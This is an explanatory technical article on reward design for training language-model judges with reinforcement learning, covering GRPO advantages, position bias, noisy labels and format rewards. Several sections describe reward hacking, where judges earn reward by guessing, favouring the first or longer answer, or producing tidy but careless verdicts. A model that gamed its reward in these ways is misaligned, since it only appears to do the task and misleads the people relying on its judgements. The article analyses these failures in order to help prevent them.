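# Reward functions for training language-model judges with reinforcement learning

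## How a judge model is trained with reinforcement learning

A language-model judge is a language model that evaluates answers. It reads a question and one or more answers, writes out some reasoning, and then gives a verdict on which answer is better or assigns scores. At first, developers prompted general-purpose models to do this. Since 2025, several research groups have trained judges with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs, a reward function assigns each output a number, and training makes outputs with higher numbers more likely. The reward function determines what the judge learns, but it can use only what a program can measure in the judge's text, such as whether the verdict matches a label or the layout is tidy. A judge may be able to meet these criteria without evaluating the answers.

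### What judges are for, and the two main kinds

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes three uses for judges. They evaluate and rank models in place of human raters, who are slow and expensive. They also supply rewards while another model is being trained, and they pick the best of several candidate answers once a model is in use. Errors do the most harm when judges supply rewards, because a model trained on a judge's verdicts also learns the judge's mistakes.

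Conventional reward models read an answer and output only a number. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *RM-R1* that this number comes with no reasoning anyone could inspect. Their judges, also called RM-R1, have 7 to 32 billion parameters and first write out criteria or a worked solution, then an evaluation, then the verdict.

A pairwise judge sees both answers in one prompt and names the better one. Some pairwise judges instead score each answer, and the higher score decides the verdict. A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, so comparing two answers takes two separate runs. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, Meta, 2025) trained both kinds, with pointwise scores from 0 to 10. A pairwise judge can compare the answers directly and detect that one handles a case the other omits, but its verdict can depend on which answer comes first. A pointwise judge avoids this order effect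 because it sees only one answer, but it may well give both answers the same score, such as 8, which leaves a tie.

### Why judging suits automatic reward

Reinforcement learning on language models is simplest when a program can check the output, for example by comparing a maths answer with the known one or by running tests on code. Most requests to chatbots, such as writing a wedding toast, have outputs that a program can't check in this way.

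"Write a toast" has no checkable answer, but a judge is asked "Which of these two toasts is better?", which has only two possible replies. If somebody has already recorded the right one, marking the judge only requires comparing its reply with the recorded one. Chen and colleagues set this out formally. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a question *x*, two answers *y_a* and *y_b*, and a label *l* identifying the better answer. The judge writes a text *j*, a program extracts the verdict *l̂* from between two answer tags in *j*, and training aims to make *l̂ = l* as often as possible.

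The labels can come from human raters or from how the pairs are constructed. Whitehouse and colleagues used the second approach to build 22,000 synthetic pairs. For 17,000 prompts that real users had typed into a chatbot, a language model wrote a distorted version of the request and answered that instead, and this off-target answer became the worse one of the pair. For another 5,000 prompts, from a collection of competition maths problems, the worse answer was a sampled solution that had reached the wrong result.

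Because a judge has so few possible verdicts, it can earn substantial reward by guessing. A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time and receives half the available reward, whereas a model that guesses at a maths problem is almost always wrong. The reward also ignores the reasoning, so a careful evaluation and a page of nonsense score the same if both end in the right letter.

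### One training step

J1 and RM-R1 use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method first published in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, uses a second model to estimate the expected reward for a given prompt. GRPO replaces that model's estimate with the average reward of several outputs sampled for the same prompt.

A training step starts with a prompt that contains the instructions to the judge, the question and the two answers. The judge produces a group of rollouts, each a complete output with its own reasoning and verdict. RM-R1 uses seven per prompt, sampled with enough randomness that they can differ. A program then extracts the verdict from each rollout, and the reward function scores it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) calls this an outcome-level reward, meaning that each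 output receives a single number at the end and the intermediate steps receive no reward of their own.

Next comes the advantage, which measures how a rollout did relative to its group. For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards *r₁* to *r_G*, the advantage of rollout *i* is

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose five of seven rollouts reach the correct verdict and earn 1, while the other two earn 0. The mean is 5/7, or about 0.71, and the standard deviation is √(5/7 × 2/7), or about 0.45. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of (1 − 0.71)/0.45, about +0.63, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.71)/0.45, about −1.58. The two wrong rollouts push harder, one for one, because they are the exception in this group.

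More generally, if a share *p* of the group is correct, each correct rollout gets an advantage of +√((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). One correct verdict among seven would get about +2.45, and the other six would get −0.41 each. If all seven rollouts agree, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the pair provides no training signal, even when all seven verdicts are wrong.

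The update then raises or lowers the probability of each rollout's text. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout has the same advantage, so a muddled sentence in a rollout with the right verdict gets reinforced along with the good ones. To keep each update small, GRPO clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the judge sampled it. With RM-R1's setting of 0.2, there is no further gain from making a token in a good rollout more than 20% more likely, or a token in a bad rollout more than 20% less likely.

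The objective also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which in RM-R1 is the judge before reinforcement learning. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, multiplied by a small coefficient (0.001 in RM-R1). It discourages the judge from producing strange text that happens to receive reward, though only weakly at that coefficient. After the update, the step repeats on new prompts.

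J1's judges have 8, 32 and 70 billion parameters, and both groups started from open models released in 2024 and 2025. Their results might not carry over to the much stronger systems of late 2026.

### Measuring position bias

A judge has position bias when its verdict tends to depend on which answer comes first. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) defines a flip as a change in the preferred answer when the two answers swap places. Detecting a flip normally requires running the judge on the same pair twice, once in each order, which doubles the compute.

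Ordinary accuracy can miss the problem entirely. Take four invented pairs and a judge that always names whichever answer comes first:

| Pair | Better answer | Verdict with A first | Verdict with B first | Correct in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A (right) | B (wrong) | no |
| 2 | A | A (right) | B (wrong) | no |
| 3 | B | A (wrong) | B (right) | no |
| 4 | B | A (wrong) | B (right) | no |

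A judge that always picks the first response scores 50% with A first and 50% with B first. Its position-consistent accuracy, the share of pairs it judges correctly in both orders, is 0%. Its flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order, is 100%. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would also score 50% in each order, but its position-consistent accuracy would be 25%, so the always-first judge does worse than chance on this measure.

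However, a low flip rate does not by itself show that a judge is accurate. A judge that always prefers the longer answer never flips, even though it ignores quality. If the longer answer is better in two of four pairs, this judge scores 50% in each order, and also 50% when a pair counts only if the judge is right in both orders.

Repeating the test in the same order doesn't reveal position bias either, because a judge that always picks the first answer will pick it again. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that reproduced their own verdicts almost perfectly despite strong position bias.

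Trained judges show the same gap between the measures. On pairs with objectively correct labels, the 70-billion-parameter pairwise J1 judge changed its verdict on 21.9% of pairs when the order of the responses was swapped, and it was right in both orders on only 61.2%. Its accuracy was 72.9% in one order and 72.3% in the other, so those two figures alone would suggest that it ignores order.

Tan and colleagues count a pair as correct if the judge picks the right answer in one order and declares a tie in the other. They count two ties, or two contradictory verdicts, as an error. For pointwise judges, Whitehouse and colleagues report the share of equal scores instead of the flip rate they report for pairwise judges, since both measure how often the judge fails to separate the answers.

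### The benchmarks

Five sets of labelled pairs recur in this research. The last column gives the measure that Whitehouse and colleagues use for each.

| Benchmark | Size | What it tests | Accuracy reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | about 3,000 pairs | Chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning | One random order |
| RM-Bench | about 4,000 samples | Noticing subtle errors without being swayed by style | One random order |
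| PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) | 10,200 and 12,700 pairs | Human preferences in the first part, objective correctness in the second | One random order |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | Telling a correct answer from a subtly wrong one in knowledge, reasoning, maths and code | Position-consistent |
| FollowBenchEval | 205 pairs | Whether an answer meets several explicit constraints | Position-consistent |

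Only JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval directly penalise a judge for changing its verdict when the two responses swap places. A gain on the other three benchmarks may come from better judgement without any reduction in position bias. Random guessing also scores lower on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, at 25% rather than 50%, because the judge must be right in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models J1 starts from, scores 69.5% on RewardBench and 32.3% on JudgeBench before J1's training.

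### Position bias in current models

Presentation order still affects the judgments of newer models. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, October 2026) gave three models pairs of machine-written news summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent results on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second both times on 794 of those, and favoured the first on one. The study's main experiments use 1,000 pairs, so if this comparison did too, order affected about nine in ten of Haiku's results. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, had 329 order-dependent pairs, 273 of them in favour of the second summary. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newest of the three, had 142.

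Those judges had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, unlike J1 or RM-R1, and this set-up may account for much of the Haiku figure in particular. Norman and colleagues measured how far a judge's share of verdicts for one position differs from one half, using chatbot answers from the MT-Bench benchmark. The difference was only 0.041 for the same Haiku model, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.094 for DeepSeek V3.2. Qwen 3 8B, which is about the size of model that academic groups can afford to train, was the worst of their 21 judges at 0.192.

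The task seems to matter at least as much as the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was close to neutral in that study, at 0.004. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a harder task, using 1,858 pairs of machine-learning experiment designs. One design in each pair came from a published paper, and the other was a near-copy with a planted flaw that typically changed about 2% of the text. Opus 4.6 picked the sound design about 66% of the time when each order was counted separately, but it was right in both orders on only 43% of pairs. The 23-point gap implies that it was right in exactly one order on about 46% of pairs, since each such pair counts as half right in the first measure and wrong in the second. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, the strongest models in the test, scored 86–88% per order and 78–79% in both, with Opus 5's answers used where Fable 5 declined to respond.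 These figures overstate the problem on everyday pairs, because Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that a panel of models already solved in both orders.

They also checked whether the one-order successes were lucky guesses. Claude Opus 4.7 compared the judge's stated reasons with a description of the planted flaw, and found that Opus 4.6 had identified the flaw in 92% of the cases it got right in only one order. If that grading is sound, a flip often comes from a judge that can see the flaw but misses it when the designs are swapped. Training has more ability to build on in such a judge than in one that is merely guessing.

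## Rewarding a correct verdict

The simplest reward for a judge depends only on whether its verdict matches the label. In J1, a pairwise judge earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. In RM-R1, the judge earns

R = 1 if *l̂* = *l*, and −1 otherwise

where, as before, *l̂* is the extracted verdict and *l* is the label. RM-R1's version looks stricter, because a wrong verdict costs the judge something instead of merely earning nothing. Under standard GRPO, however, the two versions usually have exactly the same effect.

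### The two training set-ups

Whitehouse and colleagues took the prompts for their synthetic pairs from WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT, and from the MATH problem collection. Their judges produce five rollouts per prompt. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, they tried several KL penalty strengths between 0 and 0.1 and kept 0.01, which gave the best accuracy on development data. They turned the penalty off for the 70-billion-parameter judge so that it would explore more.

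Chen and colleagues used about 72,000 pairs. About 54,000 come from the Skywork Reward Preference collection, which covers chat, safety and reasoning. They first removed about 30% of that collection because a formatting marker in the removed pairs revealed which answer was rejected. Another 8,000 are coding pairs built around deliberately introduced bugs, and 10,000 concern steps in mathematical solutions.

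Before reinforcement learning, the RM-R1 judges that start from ordinary chat models learn to imitate text from a stronger model, a step called distillation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote evaluations for about 8,700 pairs. Roughly a quarter were wrong, mostly on the harder chat questions, so Chen and colleagues gave these to OpenAI's o3 with the right answer, and o3 wrote corrected versions. The judges then trained on the remaining 64,000 or so pairs with reinforcement learning. The judges that start from DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models skip the distillation step and use all the pairs for reinforcement learning.

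Both groups report large gains. J1's 8-billion-parameter judge improved from 69.5% to 85.7% on RewardBench. But when Whitehouse and colleagues trained a conventional reward model from the same starting model on the same pairs, it reached 82.6%. Training on the data could therefore produce most of the improvement without reasoning or reinforcement learning.

Chen and colleagues added the components of RM-R1's method one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter judge. Reinforcement learning alone, with one point for a correct verdict and another for following the format, raised the judge's RewardBench score from 85.8% to 89.5%. Adding better instructions raised it to 90.8%, and adding distillation raised it to 91.4%. They conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, though it accounted for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained. It also lowered accuracy on the easier chat questions from 95.8%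 to 92.5%.

### Why a penalty changes nothing

Suppose a share *p* of the rollouts in a group is correct. With rewards of 1 and −1, the mean is 2p − 1 and the standard deviation is 2√(p(1 − p)). A correct rollout's advantage is then

(1 − (2p − 1)) / (2√(p(1 − p))) = 2(1 − p) / (2√(p(1 − p))) = √((1 − p)/p)

and a wrong rollout's advantage is

(−1 − (2p − 1)) / (2√(p(1 − p))) = −2p / (2√(p(1 − p))) = −√(p/(1 − p))

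These advantages match those given earlier for rewards of 1 and 0. For the earlier group of seven with five correct verdicts, RM-R1's reward changes the mean to 0.43 and the standard deviation to 0.90, but the advantages are still +0.63 and −1.58.

RM-R1's reward is J1's reward doubled, minus one. The two are equivalent after normalization within a group, because subtracting the group mean cancels the "minus one" and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the doubling. Rewards of 100 for a correct verdict and 50 for a wrong one would work just as well. Even without a negative reward, training in J1 lowers the probability of text that led to a wrong verdict, because a reward of 0 is below the mean of any group that contains a correct verdict.

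The KL penalty doesn't change this result. GRPO subtracts the penalty after computing the advantages, so the relative weight of reward and penalty is the same in both schemes.

### When the choice does matter

The equivalence needs two things, namely exactly two levels of reward and division by the standard deviation.

A third level can appear when the judge produces no readable verdict, for example because it runs out of space or forgets the answer tags. RM-R1's formula gives −1 for anything other than a correct verdict, so an unreadable output counts as a wrong one and the equivalence holds. But a developer might give −1 only for a readable wrong verdict and 0 for an unreadable output. Consider a group of five with two correct verdicts, two wrong ones and one unreadable output:

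| Outcome | Advantage with rewards 1, 0, 0 | Advantage with rewards 1, −1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | +1.22 | +1.12 |
| Wrong verdict | −0.82 | −1.12 |
| Unreadable output | −0.82 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, the unreadable output earns a higher reward than a wrong verdict. If the judge has a probability *q* of being right on a pair, its expected reward is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 for answering and 0 for giving no verdict. The expected reward for answering is therefore zero on a pair where the judge is guessing and negative on a pair that tends to mislead it. Training could teach such a judge to leave hard pairs undecided. This might suit an application in which a person reviews the undecided pairs, but it is not the behavior J1 and RM-R1 aim to train.

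Some variants of GRPO subtract the group mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. If p is the fraction of correct verdicts in the group, the advantages are then 1 − p and −p with rewards of 1 and 0, and twice as large with rewards of 1 and −1. Doubling every advantage has the same effect as doubling the learning rate and halving the KL coefficient, so RM-R1's KL coefficient of 0.001 would act like 0.0005. The judge would still learn to prefer the same verdicts, but it could drift further from its starting point.

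### J1's test of a negative reward

Whitehouse and colleagues added a negative reward for incorrect verdicts to the training of the 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge. By the derivation above, this should make no difference if unreadable outputs count as wrong. The judge's average over the five benchmarks, with the two parts of PPE counted as one, fell from 61.8 to 60.5. They describe this as a marginal loss and recommend rewarding only correct verdicts.

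Some of the individual differences are positive and others are negative. The last column of the table below gives the standard error of the difference, which is the typical gap in accuracy that the random choice of test pairs would produce between two equally good judges. It is calculated from the two accuracies and the number of pairs, assuming that the two measurements are independent.

| Benchmark | Pairs (approx.) | Correct verdicts rewarded | Negative reward added | Change | Standard error |
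|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preference | 10,200 | 60.3 | 60.0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| PPE, correctness | 12,700 | 59.2 | 59.1 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 85.7 | 85.4 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| RM-Bench | 4,000 | 73.4 | 70.8 | −2.6 | 1.0 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 42.0 | 44.9 | +2.9 | 3.7 |
| FollowBenchEval | 205 | 48.3 | 42.0 | −6.3 | 4.9 |

The gain on JudgeBench is 10 pairs out of 350, which is smaller than its standard error. The largest change is on FollowBenchEval, a drop of only 13 pairs out of 205. Both judges answered the same pairs, so the true standard errors are smaller if the judges tend to fail on the same ones. For example, if exactly one judge was right on a fifth of the FollowBenchEval pairs, the standard error would be about 3.1 points and the drop about twice that. One drop of that size among six comparisons isn't very surprising.

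The strongest evidence of a real effect is the 2.6-point fall on RM-Bench. However, the 4,000 samples there are about 1,300 items in three versions each, and results for versions of the same item are probably correlated. Treating each item as a single observation raises the standard error to about 1.7 points, so the fall is no longer clear evidence of an effect.

Training also adds randomness, because two runs with the same reward sample different rollouts and produce different judges. The published comparison has one figure per setting and no spread across runs. Other small changes to the set-up moved the scores by similar amounts. Removing the KL penalty lowered RM-Bench from 73.4 to 69.8, and adding a bonus for more varied output lowered FollowBenchEval from 48.3 to 42.4.

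Unreadable outputs are the other possible explanation. The test gave a negative reward for an "incorrect verdict", but its description doesn't specify whether an output with no verdict counts as incorrect. If such an output earned 0 while a wrong verdict earned −1, the two judges really did train on different rewards. If it earned −1, then mathematically the judges should differ only by chance. The results fit either reading and give little reason to prefer one form of the reward over the other.

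### Pairs that provide no signal

As noted earlier, a group provides no signal when its verdicts are all right or all wrong. How often this happens depends on the judge's probability *q* of being right on the pair and on the size of the group *G*. If the rollouts are independent, the chance of a unanimous group is

qᴳ + (1 − q)ᴳ

| Probability of a correct verdict | Unanimous groups, 5 rollouts (J1) | Unanimous groups, 7 rollouts (RM-R1) |
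|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 2% |
| 70% | 17% | 8% |
| 90% | 59% | 48% |
| 95% | 77% | 70% |

Much of the computation is therefore wasted once the judge has become good at its training pairs. The formula is symmetrical, so the figures for 95% also apply to a pair that the judge gets right only 5% of the time. The judge has the most to learn from these pairs, but it would learn nothing from about 70% of RM-R1's groups on them.

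When a few verdicts in a group differ from the rest, dividing by the standard deviation makes them count for more. In large groups, the average gradient from a pair equals the gradient of the judge's accuracy on that pair divided by √(q(1 − q)), where q is the judge's probability of being right. This multiplies the gradient by 2 when q is 50% and by about 4.6 when q is 5% or 95%. GRPO therefore doesn't quite maximise the judge's average accuracy, because it gives extra weight to pairs on which the judge is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

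Position bias can also make a group unanimous. If a judge picks the first answer in every rollout, the group is either all correct or all wrong, depending on whether the better answer comes first. Every advantage is then zero, so the correctness reward can't change the judge, however many pairs it sees.

A judge that names the first answer 90% of the time still receives a training signal from the 10% of cases in which it names the second. But if the better answer comes first in half the training prompts, the updates towards and away from the first position cancel out. The judge can then raise its reward only by using differences between the answers themselves. The correctness reward therefore encourages the judge to read the answers, but it has no term that directly penalises position bias. J1 adds such a term in its later experiments on answer order.

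### Wrong labels

The reward depends on whether the judge's verdict matches the label, but some labels are wrong. A human rater may misread an answer, and a maths solution labelled correct for its final result may contain faulty reasoning. The effect on training depends heavily on whether the errors are random.

Suppose that each label is wrong with probability *e*, regardless of what the pair contains, and that a judge picks the truly better answer with probability *a*. With rewards of 1 and 0, the judge earns 1 if both it and the label are right, or if both are wrong. Its expected reward is

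a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

With 20% of labels wrong, a judge that is right 90% of the time earns an average reward of 0.74, and one that is right 70% of the time earns 0.62. The gap between them is 0.12, down from 0.20 when all labels are correct. The better judge still earns more as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. When exactly half are wrong, every judge earns 0.5, and beyond that the worse judge earns more.

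The same factor, 1 − 2e, applies to advantages in GRPO, where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. A wrong label marks a group's correct rollouts as wrong and its wrong rollouts as correct, which reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. If six of seven rollouts pick the truly better answer but the label is wrong, those six get −0.41 each and the seventh gets +2.45. Averaged over many pairs, each rollout's advantage is 1 − 2e times what it would be with clean labels. If 20% of labels are wrong, the average advantage keeps its sign but falls to 60% of its clean-label size.

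This holds only on average. A large model that passes over a small dataset many times could memorise individual wrong labels, which the formula doesn't cover. Error rates may also differ between types of question. A judge that is strong on cleanly labelled maths could then earn more than one that is equally accurate overall but strong on noisily labelled chat. A perfect judge would still earn the most, as long as the error rate is below one half for every type.

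Systematic errors are different. Suppose 20% of labels are again wrong, but this time because raters always chose the longer answer, which was worse in 20% of pairs.

| Judge | Expected reward, random errors | Expected reward, errors favour length |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better answer | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Always picks the longer answer | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Both columns have the same number of wrong labels. If the errors are random, no judge can expect a reward above 0.80, and a judge reaches that by evaluating carefully. If the errors are systematic, a judge that measures length earns full reward, and training would turn a good judge into a bad one. More data doesn't help in that case, because new labels repeat the same error.

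The share of wrong labels is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a training set. A set with 20% random errors will probably produce a better judge than one with 5% errors that follow a pattern the judge can detect. Chen and colleagues' mix includes about 8,500 pairs from a collection concerned with length bias, and pairs in which a shorter answer is correctly labelled as better would reduce the reward for always choosing the longer one. J1's synthetic labels avoid raters' preferences, but they are all correct only if the distorted request always leads to a worse answer.

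Errors in benchmark labels have the same effect on measured accuracy. If a tenth of a benchmark's labels are wrong at random, a perfect judge scores 90%, and a true gap of 10 points between two judges is measured as 8.

### RM-R1's proof about shortcuts

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for using reinforcement learning instead of imitation alone. In their proof, they compare how strongly each kind of training favours a robust judge over a shortcut judge. The robust judge relies on a feature that always gives the true label, while the shortcut judge relies on a trivial feature, such as length or tidy formatting, that usually gives the same label.

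The argument assumes that the examples for imitation are collected from the full environment and filtered to keep only those with high reward. It also assumes that the two features disagree, which is when the shortcut fails, more often in the discarded cases than in the kept ones. The share of disagreements in the kept cases, *ε*, must then be smaller than the share in the full environment, *δ*.

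Suppose the filter keeps 80% of cases, with disagreements in 1% of the kept cases and 11% of the discarded ones. Then ε is 1%, and δ is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%.

On the filtered examples, the shortcut judge errs in a share ε of cases and the robust judge never errs. In the full environment, where a correct verdict earns a reward of 1, the shortcut judge earns 1 − δ on average and the robust judge earns 1. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.03, switching from the shortcut to the robust rule gains 1 percentage point under imitation and 3 under reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues also prove that only a judge that is right in essentially every case can earn the maximum reward.

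A small imitation set may contain no cases where the features disagree. If they disagree in one of every 10,000 filtered cases, a random sample of 8,700 has about a 42% chance of including none of those cases. Imitation training could not then distinguish between the two judges.

The mathematics is sound, but the result depends on the difference between the two sets of cases. If imitation used correct labels from the full environment, its gap would also be δ and reinforcement learning would have no advantage. The proof also compares only the best possible outcomes, so it doesn't show that GRPO will find the robust judge. If every rollout followed the same shortcut, the groups would be unanimous and provide no signal.

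RM-R1's training fits the assumptions only loosely. Reinforcement learning lets the judge write many new evaluations, including bad ones, but it uses the same collection of preference pairs as distillation. If a shortcut works on every pair in that collection, δ is zero and the correctness reward can't expose it. The formatting marker in the Skywork data would have been such a shortcut on the affected pairs, which is why Chen and colleagues had to remove those pairs by hand. When Claude's evaluations were wrong, they had o3 correct them instead of discarding the pairs, which keeps many of the hard cases that the proof assumes are missing. Defining the true label as the robust feature also rules out systematic label errors.

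Their experiments support the practical conclusion better than the proof does. The baseline is supervised fine-tuning, which here trains the model to output the right verdict without reasoning. With this training on the full dataset, the 32-billion-parameter judge averaged 77.4% over RewardBench, RM-Bench and a third benchmark, RMB. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning reached 81.2%. Nearly all of the difference came from RM-Bench (75.4% against 79.1%) and RMB (65.9% against 73.0%), while RewardBench hardly changed. Distillation on about 9,000 examples reached 79.2% without reinforcement learning, so learning to write out the reasoning accounts for a good part of the gain.

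### Two other judges with almost the same reward

*Reward Reasoning Model* (Guo, Chi and colleagues, 2025) trained a pairwise judge with a reward of +1 for selecting the right answer and −1 otherwise, the same reward used in RM-R1.

DeepSeek-GRM, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, writes its own principles and a critique, then scores each answer in the prompt. If the prompt contains two or more answers, the judge earns +1 when the answer labelled best scores strictly higher than all the others, and −1 otherwise. If the prompt contains a single answer, the judge earns +1 only when the score it gives equals the label.

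| Judge | How it states the verdict | Correct | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1, pairwise | Names an answer | 1 | 0 |
| RM-R1 | Names an answer | +1 | −1 |
| Reward Reasoning Model | Names an answer | +1 | −1 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Gives the highest score | +1 | −1, including ties for first place |

All four rewards have two levels, so under GRPO it makes no difference whether the lower level is 0 or −1. DeepSeek-GRM's treatment of ties does matter, because a judge that gives every answer an 8 always earns −1 when there is more than one answer. Guessing also succeeds less often on longer lists, since a random choice is right half the time with two answers but only a quarter of the time with four. However, DeepSeek-GRM's reward does not depend on the order of the answers below the top one or on the gaps between scores, so scores of 8 and 7 earn as much as 9 and 2.

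RewardBench results vary widely despite these similar rewards. DeepSeek-GRM, with 27 billion parameters, scored 86.0%, and the Reward Reasoning Model scored 91.2%. The best 32-billion-parameter judge in the RM-R1 family scored 91.4%, and J1's 32-billion-parameter judge, which trained on both pairwise and pointwise tasks, scored 93.6%. The systems differ in their starting models, training data and prompts. The amount of data doesn't predict the ranking, since DeepSeek-GRM scored lowest with 237,000 training examples, about ten times as many as J1 used.

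## Rewarding output format and length

A correctness reward works only if a program can find the judge's verdict. If the program looks for a letter between two answer tags but the judge writes "the second answer is slightly better", the program finds nothing, and a sound evaluation gets no more reward than a wrong one. Models often break templates they haven't practiced, so many developers add a format reward for using the required tags, regardless of the verdict.

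### What a format reward adds

RM-R1's correctness reward already scores unreadable output as a wrong verdict, so a rollout without answer tags gets a negative advantage whenever another rollout in its group is right. A separate format reward adds a signal in groups that contain no correct verdict. If six of seven rollouts are unreadable and the seventh names the wrong answer, all seven get the same correctness reward, but a format reward of 1 or 0 gives the readable one an advantage of +2.45. A format reward can also cover tags that the program doesn't need to find the verdict, such as those around the reasoning.

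How much a format reward helps depends on the starting model. Two examples come from systems that are not judges. In the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), which describes a recommender model, the share of valid outputs dropped below 50% after reinforcement learning and reached 95% once training included a format reward. The 95% came from checking five randomly chosen outputs out of 128. When the developers checked the five most probable outputs instead, those five soon became 100% valid, but the overall share rose and then fell. *STVG-R1* (2026), on a video model, reports nearly identical training curves with and without a format reward, because the starting model already handled the tags.

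### Adding the rewards, or gating one behind the other

An additive reward sums the two parts. In RM-R1's run from an untrained start, meaning an ordinary chat model without distillation, the judge earned

R = R_answer + R_format

where each part is 1 or 0. A gated reward pays for correctness only if the format is right, which amounts to multiplying the two parts instead of adding them.

TIR-Judge uses a softer gate. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters that can run Python code while they evaluate, for example to count the words in a poem. Their reward has three terms, each 1 or 0:

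- **Correctness** is 1 if the judge picks the labelled answer or, for a pointwise judge, scores the better answer strictly higher. A wrong verdict or an output that the program can't parse gets 0.
- **Format** is 1 if scores, preference labels and code all stand inside their required markers. On safety and general helpfulness prompts, the judge must also refrain from running code, which discourages pointless tool calls.
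- **Tool use** is 1 if all the code runs without errors and the judge makes at most three calls.

The total is 1 if all three terms are 1, 0.1 if the verdict is correct but the format or tool-use term is 0, and 0 if the verdict is wrong.

The difference between adding and gating is clearest in a group of seven rollouts that are all wrong, four of them well formatted. Under the additive reward, the four well-formatted rollouts earn 1 and the other three earn 0. The mean is 0.57 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each well-formatted rollout gets an advantage of +0.87 and each badly formatted one gets −1.15. Under a gated reward, all seven earn 0, so the group gives no update apart from the KL penalty. TIR-Judge discards groups in which the verdicts are all wrong or all right.

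Giving the format a smaller weight doesn't change the advantage in this case. *Vero* (2026), a training recipe for visual reasoning models, weights accuracy at 0.8 and format at 0.2. If all seven rollouts are wrong, the correctly formatted ones earn 0.2 instead of 1, but dividing by the standard deviation brings their advantage back to +0.87.

The weights do matter in mixed groups. Take three rollouts that are correct and follow every rule, two that are correct but break a rule without hiding the verdict, and two that are wrong but tidy:

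| Rollouts | Additive reward | Advantage | TIR-Judge reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 correct, rules followed | 2 | +1.15 | 1 | +1.15 |
| 2 correct, a rule broken | 1 | −0.87 | 0.1 | −0.76 |
| 2 wrong, rules followed | 1 | −0.87 | 0 | −0.97 |

With equal weights, the additive reward gives a badly formatted correct verdict the same score as a well-formatted wrong one. TIR-Judge's reward scores the correct verdict slightly higher.

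The 0.1 reward has a larger effect early in training. If two rollouts in a group are correct but untidy and the other five are wrong, the two correct ones earn 0.1 and the rest earn 0. The correct rollouts then each get an advantage of +1.58, the same as if they had earned 1. A strict gate would give that group no signal, so a judge that hadn't yet mastered the template would learn nothing from its correct verdicts.

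### When tidy guessing pays

A reward for correct formatting reinforces well-formatted verdicts whether they are right or wrong, so by itself it favours neither on average. It becomes a problem when careful work makes formatting errors more likely, because the reward then discourages careful work.

*FrameThinker* (2025) describes this problem in a video model that can take actions before it answers. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model soon stopped taking actions, because a malformed action could lose it all reward, while an immediate answer, even a random guess, reliably earned the format reward. The developers removed the format reward, but an invalid action still ended the attempt and forfeited the accuracy reward.

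A pairwise judge is more exposed to this than most models because a guess between two answers is right half the time. Suppose careful reasoning gives the correct verdict in 70% of readable outputs but sometimes breaks the template and receives no reward, while a quick guess always follows the template. The table shows the share of careful outputs that must follow the template before careful reasoning gets a higher average reward than guessing.

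| Reward | Expected reward for guessing | Tidy share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, equal weights | 1.5 | 88% |
| Additive, 0.8 correctness and 0.2 format | 0.6 | 79% |
| Gated | 0.5 | 71% |

A gate reduces the incentive to guess but doesn't remove it. If careful reasoning breaks the template in a third of outputs, guessing earns more under all three rewards. In that case, the developer would do better to teach the judge the template before reinforcement learning begins.

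*GDPO* (2026) instead proposes normalising each reward separately within the group before adding them. In a group of two rollouts where one fails both criteria, ordinary GRPO gives the other an advantage of +1 whether it meets one criterion or both. Separate normalisation gives it +1 for one and +2 for both, before a final rescaling across the batch. In tool-calling experiments, the method improved both format and correctness. But it makes no difference in the all-wrong group above, because the correctness part is zero for every rollout, so the tidy ones still get +0.87.

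*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of training logs and lessons, reports four failed attempts at this approach and recommends giving secondary rewards only when the output is correct. Those failures are weak evidence, since one run was unstable and another ran out of memory. Neither work trained judges.

### Results from trained judges

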